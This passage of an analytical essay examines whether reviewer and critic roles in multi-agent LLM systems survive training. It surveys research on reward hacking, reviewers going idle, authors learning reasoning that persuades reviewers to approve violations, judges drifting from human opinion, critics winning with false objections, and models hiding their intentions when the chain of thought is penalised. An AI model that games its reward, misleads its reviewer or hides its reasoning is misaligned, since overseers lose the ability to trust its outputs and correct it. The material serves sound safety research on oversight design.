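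A developer can estimate these rates by running the reviewer on past cases whose real cause is now known, including plenty that the author got right. The rule also assumes that spoiling a correct diagnosis does as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place. If a mistaken objection only sends the case to an engineer, it does less harm, and the check is worth running more often.

### Who decides that a check is needed?

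The weak point in Herd's design is the first call. An agent that has searched one-sidedly will underestimate its own chance of being wrong, which is one of the inputs to the rule, so it can skip the review meant to correct its bias. The earlier table of odds included an agent that put its chance of being wrong at 3%, when all the evidence would have put it at 20%. The rule calls for the three-minute review at 20% but not at 3%, where the reviewer would correct one or two diagnoses in every 100 and spoil about five.

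The agent can misjudge the stakes as well. If it is sure that the update caused the outage, restoring the old version looks like a routine repair, and it may overlook the security hole. Giving the first call to a separate model, as Herd suggested, would help only if that model examined the planned action directly. A summary that describes a routine repair with 97% confidence would pass on both mistakes.

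Agents can also use too many subagents. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes launched 50 for a simple question. The company found that agents are poor judges of how much effort a task needs, so it wrote guidelines into the prompts. Under these guidelines, finding a simple fact takes one agent and three to ten tool calls, a comparison takes two to four subagents, and complex research takes more than ten. This makes the decision easier, but the lead agent still has to judge which kind of task it has.

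For the most important decisions, ordinary code can require a review whenever an action would delete data, spend more than a set amount, change security settings or be hard to undo, however confident the agent is. For other decisions, the scaffold can use the agent's past error rate on similar cases instead of the agent's own estimate.

Rules like these will still miss some important beliefs, especially those that the agent forms early and never presents as decisions. The scaffold can look for these gaps by reviewing a random sample of what it let through. Suppose it lets through 1,000 diagnoses a month and reviews 50 of them afterwards, when the review no longer delays a repair. At $2 per review, this costs $100 a month. If the real cause later turns out to be different in ten of the 50, the agent is wrong in about 20% of the diagnoses that the scaffold lets through, and the shop should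 start reviewing such diagnoses before the agent acts.

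## Would training keep the bias check or wear it away?

The rule for when a check is worth running treats the reviewer's error rates as fixed. If developers keep training the agent, those rates will change, and the reviewer may get better at checking or stop checking altogether.

### The dilemma

The LessWrong commenter objected that training will push against a scripted bias check if the check lowers the agent's score, and should make the script unnecessary if the check raises it.

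Herd first replied that developers might never train the system as a whole. Long tasks are expensive to run repeatedly, so he expected developers to train the parts separately and script how they fit together. He thought that people, too, learn to manage long projects mostly by reasoning and picking up general principles, and only partly from how their own projects turn out. He also replied that a check used only on important questions would add little overhead.

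Herd took the success of r1 and QwQ as a sign that end-to-end training wouldn't be very useful. The commenter drew the opposite conclusion, because both models were products of end-to-end training. By the end, both expected some end-to-end training but hadn't settled how much.

Herd's point about expense looks weaker now. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says its Kimi K2.5 model learned through reinforcement learning to direct up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 steps. But Moonshot trained only the part of the system that assigns work and left the subagents unchanged, so Herd was partly right about training in pieces.

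Even if training teaches a model to question itself, a separate reviewer may catch errors that the model misses. The model checks its work in a context full of its own earlier reasoning, which a scaffold can leave out of what the reviewer sees. Training on results can also reinforce a habit only if the model already shows it sometimes.

### Three ways to train the parts

In the simplest case, developers train a model on other tasks and then put a fixed scaffold around it. The check plays no part in training, so training can't reward the model for weakening it. The check may still change when the developers switch to a new model. A more sycophantic model, for example, might write gentler objections.

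Developers can instead train all the roles on the same reward, based on the outcome. In the outage example, the author, reviewer and judge would each earn a point if the final diagnosis is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the author alone is right 80% of the time, a reviewer that does nothing still earns a point 80% of the time.

The remaining option is to give each role its own reward. The reviewer might earn a point for judging the author's diagnosis correctly, regardless of what the system finally does.

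Training can't delete a call written into ordinary code, but it can make the call ineffective. The scaffold will still prompt the reviewer for evidence against the update, but the reviewer can learn to reply that it found none without opening a log. The judge can also learn to ignore the reviewer's objections. Herd's scripted review is more vulnerable, because if the model behind its first call learns to answer that nothing needs checking, the rest of the review never runs.

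Herd wondered whether an advanced agent would want to remove the script. He thought it might value the check as part of itself or see it as an external limit on its freedom of thought. Training on results could make the check ineffective even if the agent never wanted to remove it.

### When a check earns its place

Under an outcome reward, training favours a check if

gain in graded correctness × reward for a correct answer > penalty for the extra work

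Graded correctness is the share of answers the grader marks correct. The penalty is whatever the developers deduct for extra tokens, steps or time.

Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points, and a check raises graded correctness from 75% to 77%, adding an average of 2 points per question. If the developers deduct one point for every 1,000 tokens and the check uses 3,000, the agent loses 3 points by running it. Training will therefore push the agent to skip the check even though the check makes it more accurate.

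Developers may make such a trade on purpose. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes training a small model to assign work to tools and other agents. When the researchers halved the tool-cost threshold in the reward, token use fell by 14% and accuracy on mathematics fell from 82.3% to 79.2%.

Running the check rarely, as Herd suggested, doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the agent checks a random 1 in 20 questions, the average penalty falls from 3 points to 0.15, but the average gain also falls, from 2 points to 0.1, so training still discourages the check, though more weakly. The check survives if the agent runs it on questions where it helps more. If it raises accuracy by 8 percentage points on those questions, each check brings a gain of 8 points and a penalty of 3.

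Herd wanted the agent to pick important questions, which aren't necessarily the ones where a check helps most. If every correct answer earns 100 points, an important question counts no more than a trivial one. Developers could give 500 points for correct answers to important questions, and raising accuracy on them by 2 percentage points would then add an average of 10 points per question.

The condition refers to *graded* correctness because the grader may reward something other than the truth. Suppose users state a view in 100 conversations and are right in 80 of them, and the grader marks answers correct when they agree with the user and wrong when they don't. An agent that always agrees gets a perfect score but is right 80% of the time. A check that corrects ten of the 20 wrong views, and leaves the right ones unchanged, raises the agent's true accuracy to 90% and lowers its graded score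 to 90%. Training will discourage this check even if it has no other downside.

Real graders probably reward a mixture of agreement and truth. If the grader rewards agreement in a share *q* of these conversations and truth in the rest, the check changes the graded score by

10 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 10 × (1 − 2*q*) percentage points

A free check survives if *q* is below 50%. With the 3-point penalty from before, *q* has to be below 35%.

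So the dilemma affects the two biases differently. Confirmation bias makes an agent wrong more often, so training that rewards correct answers also rewards correcting the bias. Motivated reasoning in a model leads towards the conclusions that training rewarded. If developers keep the same reward, a check loses points whenever it moves the agent away from one of those conclusions. The check can only last if developers change the reward or leave the check out of training. Herd similarly expected end-to-end training to strengthen some biases and weaken others that hurt performance.

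### Why a useful check can get too little credit

Even a check that meets the condition may not receive a clear training signal. Distinguishing 77% accuracy from 75% with reasonable confidence takes about 3,600 runs with the check and 3,600 without it, whereas a penalty for length shows up in every run. Even differences too small to be statistically significant can affect training, so a small advantage should add up over enough runs, but until then chance can easily outweigh it.

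The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of ways to train groups of agents, argues that it becomes hard to tell which steps mattered when every step shares equally in the final reward. In its example, a critic's message explaining why a plan won't work turns a 1,500-step run from failure into success, but gets the same credit as the routine messages around it. The argument is informal, with no proof or rate. The survey found only one method that estimates a single message's contribution by comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise.

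A developer could make this comparison by rerunning the task from just before the critic's message, several times with the message and several times without it. If six of eight runs succeed with it and three of eight without it, the developer should give the message a good deal of credit. The extra runs take a lot of compute, especially late in a long task.

### A role that goes idle

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, observed a role weaken during training. They studied ReMA, a system in which two roles take turns solving mathematics problems. A planner breaks the problem down and monitors progress, and a worker carries out the steps. Both roles use the same weights with different prompts, and every turn gets equal credit for the final answer.

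To measure a role's influence, the researchers stopped the model from attending to one of that role's turns and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Both roles had substantial influence before training. During training, the worker's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The worker often left its turns blank or just copied or summarised the planner's, and the planner ended up doing nearly all the reasoning.

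The table shows average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems, for models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights.

| System | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two roles, trained on one outcome reward (ReMA) | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Single agent, trained on an outcome reward | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two roles, with the researchers' corrections to training | 58.4% | 62.5% |

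Training ReMA slightly raised its average score even as the worker went idle, but a single trained agent scored higher. On one of the seven sets, the smaller model's score fell from 75.0% to 74.4% with training. Adding an instruction not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6% and restored some of the worker's influence.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides the credit for a run by its number of turns. Suppose two runs start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn of the shorter run gets half the credit and each turn of the longer run gets a sixth, so other things being equal, training reinforces the shorter run's choices three times as strongly. Early in training, runs with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter, so the formula favoured them.

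This explanation seems incomplete. The researchers say the formula also favours short runs when both answers are wrong, but their equation implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number enlarges penalties as well as rewards. The formula's overall effect should therefore depend on how often the system is right. Consistent with this, removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

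The researchers also added two rewards, one of which gives a turn more credit the more it influences the next turn. A single run is poor evidence of influence, so they average over turns that express a similar idea in other runs.

The other reward teaches the worker when to start again. The worker can issue a restart signal, which discards its own earlier replies and keeps the planner's instructions. The researchers compare how likely the model was to produce its final reply with and without the discarded text. If the final answer is right, the restart earns a point when discarding the text made that answer more likely and loses a point when it made the answer less likely. If the final answer is wrong, the scoring is reversed.

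A restart resembles a fresh context that the model learns to give itself. Even without training, accuracy rose by about 8% on two of eight sets of problems when the researchers told ReMA's worker that it could discard earlier replies. In the fully trained system, the restart reward mattered less than the other changes. On a set of olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.3% with all three changes, 50.6% without the restart reward, 47.9% with the division left in, and 45.3% without the reward for influence.

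ReMA's worker went idle even though the system scored higher when both roles contributed. The dilemma doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that training works against a structure only if the structure lowers the score. Here, training seems to have followed how the formula divided the credit, and a useful bias check could disappear for the same reason.

The experiment covered only mathematics and one family of fairly small models, and some of the differences rest on very few problems. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the corrected 7B system solved just one more than the single agent. The role that went idle was the one assigned the calculations, while the role that monitored progress took over, so the result doesn't suggest that training makes critics in particular go idle.

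Rewarding a critic for its influence would be risky. Brown and colleagues' false expert notes strongly influenced their judges. A critic rewarded for changing what happens next could earn that reward with a false objection, and only the reward for the final answer would discourage this.

### An orchestrator that stops delegating

ReMA's code calls both roles every time, but in Moonshot's system a model called the orchestrator decides whether to create subagents and what to ask them, according to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). During training, the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing everything itself, which the report calls "serial collapse".

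Moonshot countered this by rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents. That reward invited a trick in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, so the company added another reward for the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. The full reward is

reward = quality of the result + *λ*₁ × reward for creating subagents + *λ*₂ × share of subtasks finished

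The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ shrink to zero during training, so that by the end only the result counts.

As training went on, the orchestrator delegated more and its accuracy rose. On broad searches, the swarm of subagents scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. It seems that a temporary extra reward for delegating can keep a useful structure in place until the structure improves results enough to last without it. However, Moonshot also chose training tasks that suit parallel work, and it hasn't published how quickly it withdrew the extra reward. On less suitable tasks, the orchestrator might well go back to working alone.

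A developer could encourage a bias check in the same way, by rewarding the agent early in training for running it and then phasing the reward out. But a reward for finishing subtasks wouldn't prevent empty checks, because a critic can finish its task by reporting that it found nothing. The reward would have to depend on whether the critic finds errors that the developer already knows about.

Moonshot also froze the subagents, keeping their weights unchanged during training, because whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each subagent did. Freezing a reviewer would stop it from learning to be idle. But the orchestrator could still learn to ignore the reviewer, or to stop calling it if calls are optional.

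How developers count steps can also favour one design over another. Moonshot counts "critical steps", adding the orchestrator's own step at each stage to the steps of the slowest subagent. Five committee members that each take 20 steps in parallel count as 21 critical steps. An author that takes 20 steps, followed by a reviewer that takes eight, counts as 21 + 9 = 30. A limit on critical steps would therefore discourage the reviewer more, even though the committee uses more than three times as much computation.

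Once an orchestrator has dropped a check, it may have trouble learning to use it again. The orchestrator in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* formed a similar habit. Without a reward for variety, it quickly settled on one way of using its tools and reached a lower final accuracy. According to the survey on orchestration traces, records of runs in which an orchestrator created an agent can't show what would have happened if it hadn't. Likewise, if no run includes the check, the training data can't show what the check would have caught. A scaffold can prevent this by forcing the check to run in a random share of the training runs.

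### Debate inside one model

If the other half of the dilemma is right, a useful check should appear inside the model without a script. The best evidence for this comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026). They compared the reasoning of r1 and QwQ on 8,262 problems with that of similar models that hadn't been trained to reason at length. They used another model to look for conversation-like exchanges, such as a question followed by an answer, a shift to another viewpoint, or a clash between two views.

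Such exchanges were much more common in the reasoning models, even after the researchers adjusted for text length. Questions followed by answers were 35 percentage points more common in r1 than in DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. Clashes between views were 29 percentage points more common in QwQ than in its counterpart. On one chemistry problem, r1's output repeatedly included objections to its own assumptions, while DeepSeek-V3's output contained no self-corrections and gave a wrong answer.

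To find out whether outcome rewards produce this behaviour, Kim and colleagues trained a small pretrained model, Qwen2.5-3B, on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The reward was 90% for correct answers and 10% for correct formatting, with none for debate or self-questioning.

Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and clashes between views became more common. By step 120, the model was writing as "we", noting that an attempt had failed and suggesting another approach, such as using negative numbers.

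This supports the commenter's view that training can put a useful habit into the weights. It also fits the survival condition, because the reward included no penalty for extra work. But self-criticism is unusually easy in this game. The model can add up its own result and see at once that it missed the target, whereas the agent in the outage example has to open the server list to find out that it is wrong. The researchers report similar results for telling true political headlines from fabricated ones, where errors are less obvious.

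The exchanges may not be a search for counter-evidence either. A model can shift viewpoint many times by trying one sum after another, without testing any belief it holds. The model also showed little increase in reconciling opposing views, which is closer to what a judge does.

An earlier result suggests that outcome training doesn't teach a model every useful check. QwQ-32B's reasoning often includes objections to its own ideas, yet Jhaveri and colleagues' instruction to think in opposites still improved its results in the number game. Most of QwQ's training probably didn't reward testing hypotheses, so it may not have taught the model that particular check.

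Shifts of viewpoint became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. The decline may be harmless, but it points to another way that training could wear away a check. As the author improves, the check has fewer errors to catch but takes just as much computation. Training can then remove the check because the training tasks rarely require it, and the agent won't have it when an unfamiliar task makes it useful again.

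The habits a model starts with also affect how well later training works. Kim and colleagues first taught some copies of the model to imitate dialogues between several characters, and others to imitate a single voice solving the same problems correctly. At step 40 of the later training on results, the dialogue copies solved 38% of the arithmetic problems and the single-voice copies 28%. With a small Llama model, the figures at step 150 were 40% and 18%. So it might help to train a model on examples of looking for counter-evidence, as Jhaveri and colleagues did, before training it on results. It is unknown whether the habit would last through that second stage.

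### Paying the reviewer for its own verdicts

None of these experiments trained a role whose job was to find counter-evidence. A developer who wanted to train such a role would have to choose its reward, and the obvious choices have drawbacks.

The shop's reviewer catches half of the author's 20 wrong diagnoses in every 100 and rejects 5% of the right ones. If it earns one point for each correct verdict, accepting everything earns 80 points. Careful review earns 86, with 76 points for accepting right diagnoses and 10 for catching wrong ones. The difference is only six points, so a modest penalty for extra work would again make accepting everything the better strategy.

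The developer can widen the gap by awarding four points for each correct verdict on a wrong answer. Accepting everything still earns 80 points, and so does rejecting everything. Careful work now earns 76 + 40 = 116 points, which leaves much more room for a penalty.

But this reward can make the reviewer too quick to object. A reviewer that catches half of the wrong answers and rejects 20% of the right ones earns 64 + 40 = 104 points, compared with the 80 it would earn by never objecting. If it has a veto, it corrects 10 wrong answers and spoils 16 right ones, so the system would be more accurate without the reviewer. Under this reward, the reviewer's objections should go to a judge that can check them against the records.

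The reward also needs a check on correctness that doesn't depend on the roles. If another language model scores the critic, the critic can raise its score by writing more or by learning what that model rates highly. The survey on orchestration traces describes CriticLean as one of the few methods that avoid this. It trains a critic using Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. For the shop, the equivalent would be past outages whose cause engineers have since established.

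The developer can also use past outages to test whether the reviewer still helps. At intervals during training, the developer can run the system on a fixed set of outages that the author misdiagnosed, once with the reviewer's reply and once with a blank in its place. If the system corrects as many diagnoses with the blank, the reviewer has stopped contributing, even if its replies look thorough.

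## Can training teach an author to persuade its own reviewer?

A reviewer can stop being useful even while it reads every diagnosis. If the author has learned to write reasoning that wins approval, the reviewer can approve more of the wrong diagnoses.

Of every 100 diagnoses the author makes, 20 are wrong. The shop's reviewer rejects half of those and 5% of the 80 right ones, so it approves 86, of which 10 are wrong. Suppose that after more training the author is still wrong 20 times, but argues well enough that the reviewer approves 18 of those diagnoses. The approval rate rises from 86% to 94% even though the author is no more accurate, and an approved diagnosis is now wrong 19% of the time instead of 12%.

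### Reasoning that excuses the answer

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, looked for this kind of reasoning in Meta's Llama 3 8B. They used reinforcement learning to reward behaviour that they would later forbid. In one setting, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they trained one model to choose safe options over gambles, one to choose the gambles, one to choose a reward now over a larger one later, and one to choose the later reward.

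At intervals during training, the researchers gave each model a "constitution", a list of principles requiring the opposite of what training had rewarded. The model had to reason through them in writing before answering about 60 test questions. Compliance with the constitution fell over ten rounds of training in all five settings. The models justified their answers by misinterpreting the principles or playing down the harm. In one case, the model was supposed to choose the greatest long-term benefit but chose the immediate reward, reasoning in part that "I may not even need it in a year".

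To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the constitution, the question and the model's reasoning, along with a list of warning signs such as vague statements and leaps of logic. Gemini scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average score rose steadily over training. One of the two researchers also scored 50 examples. The human and Gemini scores matched in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, and in one case they were at opposite ends of the scale. With scores grouped into low and high, agreement was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

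The agreement is good, but all 50 examples came from one setting, and the rater knew what the experiment was testing for. Gemini's scores may also partly reflect the violation itself, because the reasoning it scored usually showed that a violation was coming.

The researchers then added a reviewer, a copy of the Llama model without the extra training. It judged whether each answer kept to the spirit of the constitution, once from the answer alone and once from the answer and its reasoning. As training went on, there were more cases in which the reviewer caught the violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after reading the reasoning. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the reviewer, this happened in at most 2 of about 60 cases, however long the author had trained.

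The training never rewarded the author for convincing this reviewer. The persuasive reasoning was a by-product of rewarding one kind of answer and then asking for another.

The experiment also separates motivated reasoning from sycophancy better than the tests with planted hints do. The models argued against their instructions, so they weren't just going along with what they were told. Models with opposite training argued for opposite options on the same questions. Training may have changed what a model believed as well as what it favoured, but that wouldn't fully explain why it misinterpreted principles that specified what to prefer.

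### How far the result reaches

The number of fooled reviews may have risen partly because the author broke the constitution more often as training went on. A reviewer fooled by a steady tenth of violations would be fooled once in 10 violations and five times in 50. Howe and Carroll also counted only the cases in which the reasoning misled the reviewer, and didn't report how often it helped the reviewer catch a violation it would otherwise have missed.

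Llama 3 8B is small and old by current standards, and the researchers ran each experiment once. They deliberately created the conflict by making every training example reward what the constitution forbade. They doubt that a leading developer would train a model this way, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the examples conflicted with the constitution.

In four of the five settings, the prompt asked the model which answer it thought was right before it worked through the principles, which may encourage it to justify that answer afterward. When the researchers simply told the models to follow the constitution, compliance was higher on average but still fell during training in most settings.

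No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a larger author model. A larger model might follow the constitution more reliably, or it might write more convincing excuses. The result with Gemini shows only that a more capable reviewer can detect a weak author's excuses.

### Drift without any training

An author and a judge can also drift away from human opinion without any change to their weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model play both roles to edit 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Human readers scored each version using the same rubric, without seeing the conversation.

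With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. As the essays were rewritten, the judge's scores rose far above the readers', and the readers thought the last version was worse than the one before. The judge and the readers agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. On the rubric's other items, such as how well the essay developed its ideas, the readers saw little improvement, or even a decline, after the first rewrite.

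Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds each role was given. When both were given the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the readers', more so with three rounds than with one. When one role was given three rounds and the other one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspected that as the shared conversation grows, the instructions that distinguish the two roles become a smaller part of each role's input.

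A copy of the judge that saw only the current essay gave scores close to the readers', so using the same model in both roles doesn't explain the drift by itself. This is another reason to give a reviewer a fresh context for every round of revision. But there were only 23 essays in each condition, so limiting what the judge saw may have reduced the gap between its scores and the readers' without removing it.

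GPT-4 drifted less than GPT-3.5, but this doesn't mean that larger models are always safer in such loops. Alexander Pan's *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulated agent that rewrites its social media posts to attract more engagement. Over several rounds, GPT-4's posts became more engaging but also more toxic, even when it was prompted to avoid toxicity. The problem was worse in the larger models of Anthropic's Claude 3 family. This failure differs from the one in the essay experiment, where the judge overrated the work. The social media agent did get more engagement, but it caused harm that its goal didn't mention.

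### When approval is the reward

The risk is more direct when developers train the author on the reviewer's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model supplies the reward. The author was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, and the researchers used those answers only to measure the results.

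The author started at just under 67% accuracy. Training on the judge's approval raised this to a peak of 72.6%, after which accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answer was right, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge never changed, so the solutions the author had learned to write must have caused these shifts.

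The judge read only the author's written solution, not its private chain of thought. Hiding the chain of thought from a reviewer therefore isn't enough to prevent persuasion if the author can argue for its answer in the solution.

Some reviewers are easier to exploit than others. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain decisions made by access rules, which allow or block an action based on ten facts about it. The facts have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which facts settled each decision and score the model's explanation against them. They then replaced this exact checker with flawed ones, but still used the exact score to measure true quality.

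Before training, they also measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. In the table, true quality has a maximum of 1 and started at 0.73.

| Checker used as the reward | Preferred the worse explanation | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 (two runs) |
| Can't tell some related facts apart | 3% | 0.84 and 0.81 (two runs) |
| Too generous, first version | 21% | 0.67 |
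| Too generous, second version | 13% | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 50% | 0.71 |

The two generous checkers did the most damage. Each missed a fault that the model could learn to put in its explanations, and by the end they gave average scores of 0.94 and 0.97. The checker that ignored the reasons did less harm, even though it preferred the worse explanation half of the time. It soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

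This suggests that developers auditing a reviewer should look especially for undeserved approval. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure from how often a checker ranked explanations wrongly, whether it erred towards generosity, and how quickly it began giving everything full marks. They couldn't predict the size of the damage, which varied between repeats. Training against a model's verdict doesn't always cause harm, since a language model judge caused none in this experiment.

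Sharing weights between the author and the verifier adds another problem. With a separate verifier, the author can raise its reward only by writing things the verifier would already approve. If the two share weights, training can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient, until it approves almost everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which describes a method for training a model on its own verdicts, warns of this "always-yes collapse".

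### Would a stronger reviewer be enough?

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges of different sizes and kinds on general requests, most of which have no single right answer. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. They then trained author models to win the smaller judges' approval.

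When judges scored answers without reasoning first, every author ended up with high marks from its own judge and falling marks from gpt-oss-120b. A larger judge raised the peak of gpt-oss-120b's marks and delayed their decline, but didn't prevent it. When judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's marks rose along with the judge's own. One author had nevertheless learned to mislead both its own judge and gpt-oss-120b, and did so in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected.

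In a public test of creative writing, GPT-4.1 was the judge and preferred the answers of the same author, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A developer who trains against one reviewer and audits with a stronger one could therefore miss the problem, because the same answers may fool both. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the problem didn't fix it.

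Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem in advance either. The largest judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the smallest reasoning judge in the main comparison did (0.88 versus 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the two judges had very different effects on the authors they trained. A developer has to test a reviewer on what the current author writes, because answers collected before training don't contain the habits the author has learned since.

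Strong reviewers also cost more to run. Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning judge can need at least as much computation as the author it trains. To save money, a developer might have a small reviewer pass doubtful cases to a larger one. Howe and Carroll point out that this fails when the author's reasoning convinces the small reviewer, which then doesn't pass the case on.

A developer could use a reviewer that looks at different evidence instead of a stronger reader. Howe and Carroll suggest probes on the author's activations, like those Mirtaheri and Belkin used to detect the influence of planted hints. In that experiment, hints changed answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems. If that pattern holds more widely, motivated reasoning will be most common where answers are hardest to check, and probes could be especially useful there. But nobody trained those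 models to evade the probes, so the results don't show whether a probe would stay reliable if its output became part of the reward.

### Training a critic alongside the author

Kenton and colleagues' main remedy was to train a critic together with the author. One model played both roles, using different prompts. The author wrote a solution, the critic responded to it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the author, the author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

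The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without one, and then held steady instead of falling. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the known answers. The steadiness matters more than the two points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

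The critic had to be trained too, because in preliminary tests a critic with fixed weights did no better than no critic. So although freezing a reviewer's weights would keep it from going idle, it may also leave the reviewer unable to keep up with an author that is still learning.

The critic didn't become a fair reviewer, however. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did and behaved the same way as a critic prompted to attack. This happened because a critic that admits the author is right loses votes, which lowers its reward. A prompt isn't enough to make a reviewer free to report that it found no problems if reporting no problems lowers its reward.

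Critics can exploit the judge too. When critiques could be any length, the critic soon won almost every case, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. This solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) supports this caution. Debate training made the author more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the problems in the Wells experiment were easier and that its model could already solve most of them before training, so the two results aren't directly comparable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews both experiments and concludes that preventing debaters from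 exploiting the judge is still an open problem.

It isn't clear how many rounds the exchange needs. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, letting the author answer the critic made the judge more reliable and the author more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that such replies made no difference with debaters that hadn't been through this kind of training. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and the critic helped only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge alone. In the shop, a critic that can't diagnose outages better than the judge may therefore add little.

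Debate training is also slower, because only half of each batch trains the author to solve problems and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. The results cover only math problems with definite answers, where a judge can often check an objection for itself.

### Training explanations that a verifier can check

In a prover-verifier game, developers train the reviewer as well. A prover writes solutions, and its task is sometimes to make a right answer convincing and sometimes a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell the right solutions from the wrong ones, and the two take turns training. The goal is a verifier that accepts the prover's right answers and rejects wrong ones, however convincing the explanation.

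*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that an earlier version of this game, from 2024, made solutions easier to check but less accurate. A model trained with it solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

They avoided most of this loss of accuracy by splitting the prover in two. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. In their version of the older game, accuracy was 22.3%. After one round of retraining the verifier, the translator assigned to defend wrong answers needed more training to find convincing arguments, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

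The evidence for that improvement is limited. Kim and Lee used small, old models, ran two rounds, and didn't test whether people found the explanations easier to check. The verifier also needs problems with known answers to learn from.

The translator has another drawback for an agent, because it writes the reasons after the solver has reached its answer. A verifier can still check whether those reasons support the answer, but they might leave out what led the solver to it. For example, the translator's account of an outage might omit the solver's bias toward a diagnosis that would please the user.

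### Keeping the verdict out of the reward

The simplest way to avoid training an author to persuade its reviewer is never to reward it for the reviewer's approval. The developer trains the author on something else and adds the reviewer only when the agent is deployed. This removes the direct pressure to persuade, but persuasive reasoning could still appear, as it did in Howe and Carroll's experiment. The developer could also let the reviewer's verdicts shape the author by accident, for example by testing several versions and keeping the one that the reviewer approves most often.

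Using a reviewer's verdict to punish bad reasoning can also backfire. Howe and Carroll cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that models can learn to hide their intentions when training penalises what they write in their chain of thought. So a reviewer that reads the reasoning may be most useful when its verdict does not affect training.

A developer who doesn't train the author on its reviewer's approval loses a training signal, and how much that matters depends on what else the developer can measure. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training on the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 6 points at its peak, or about 8 with a critic. A developer with no other source of feedback would give up that gain, but one who knows the right answers would lose nothing, because training on them directly worked better than training on approval, with or without a critic.

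Even then, rewarding only right answers may not improve the reasons behind them. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the quality of explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.71 when the reward did not depend on it. An exact check on the reasons raised it to about 0.87, but few real tasks have such a check.

The shop can train the author on some past outages, rewarding correct diagnoses, and keep the rest for testing the reviewer. After each round of training, the reviewer judges the retrained author's diagnoses of the test outages with and without the author's reasoning. If the reviewer approves more wrong diagnoses when it reads the reasoning, the shop should withhold the reasoning or replace the reviewer. The test results must not affect the author's reward either.
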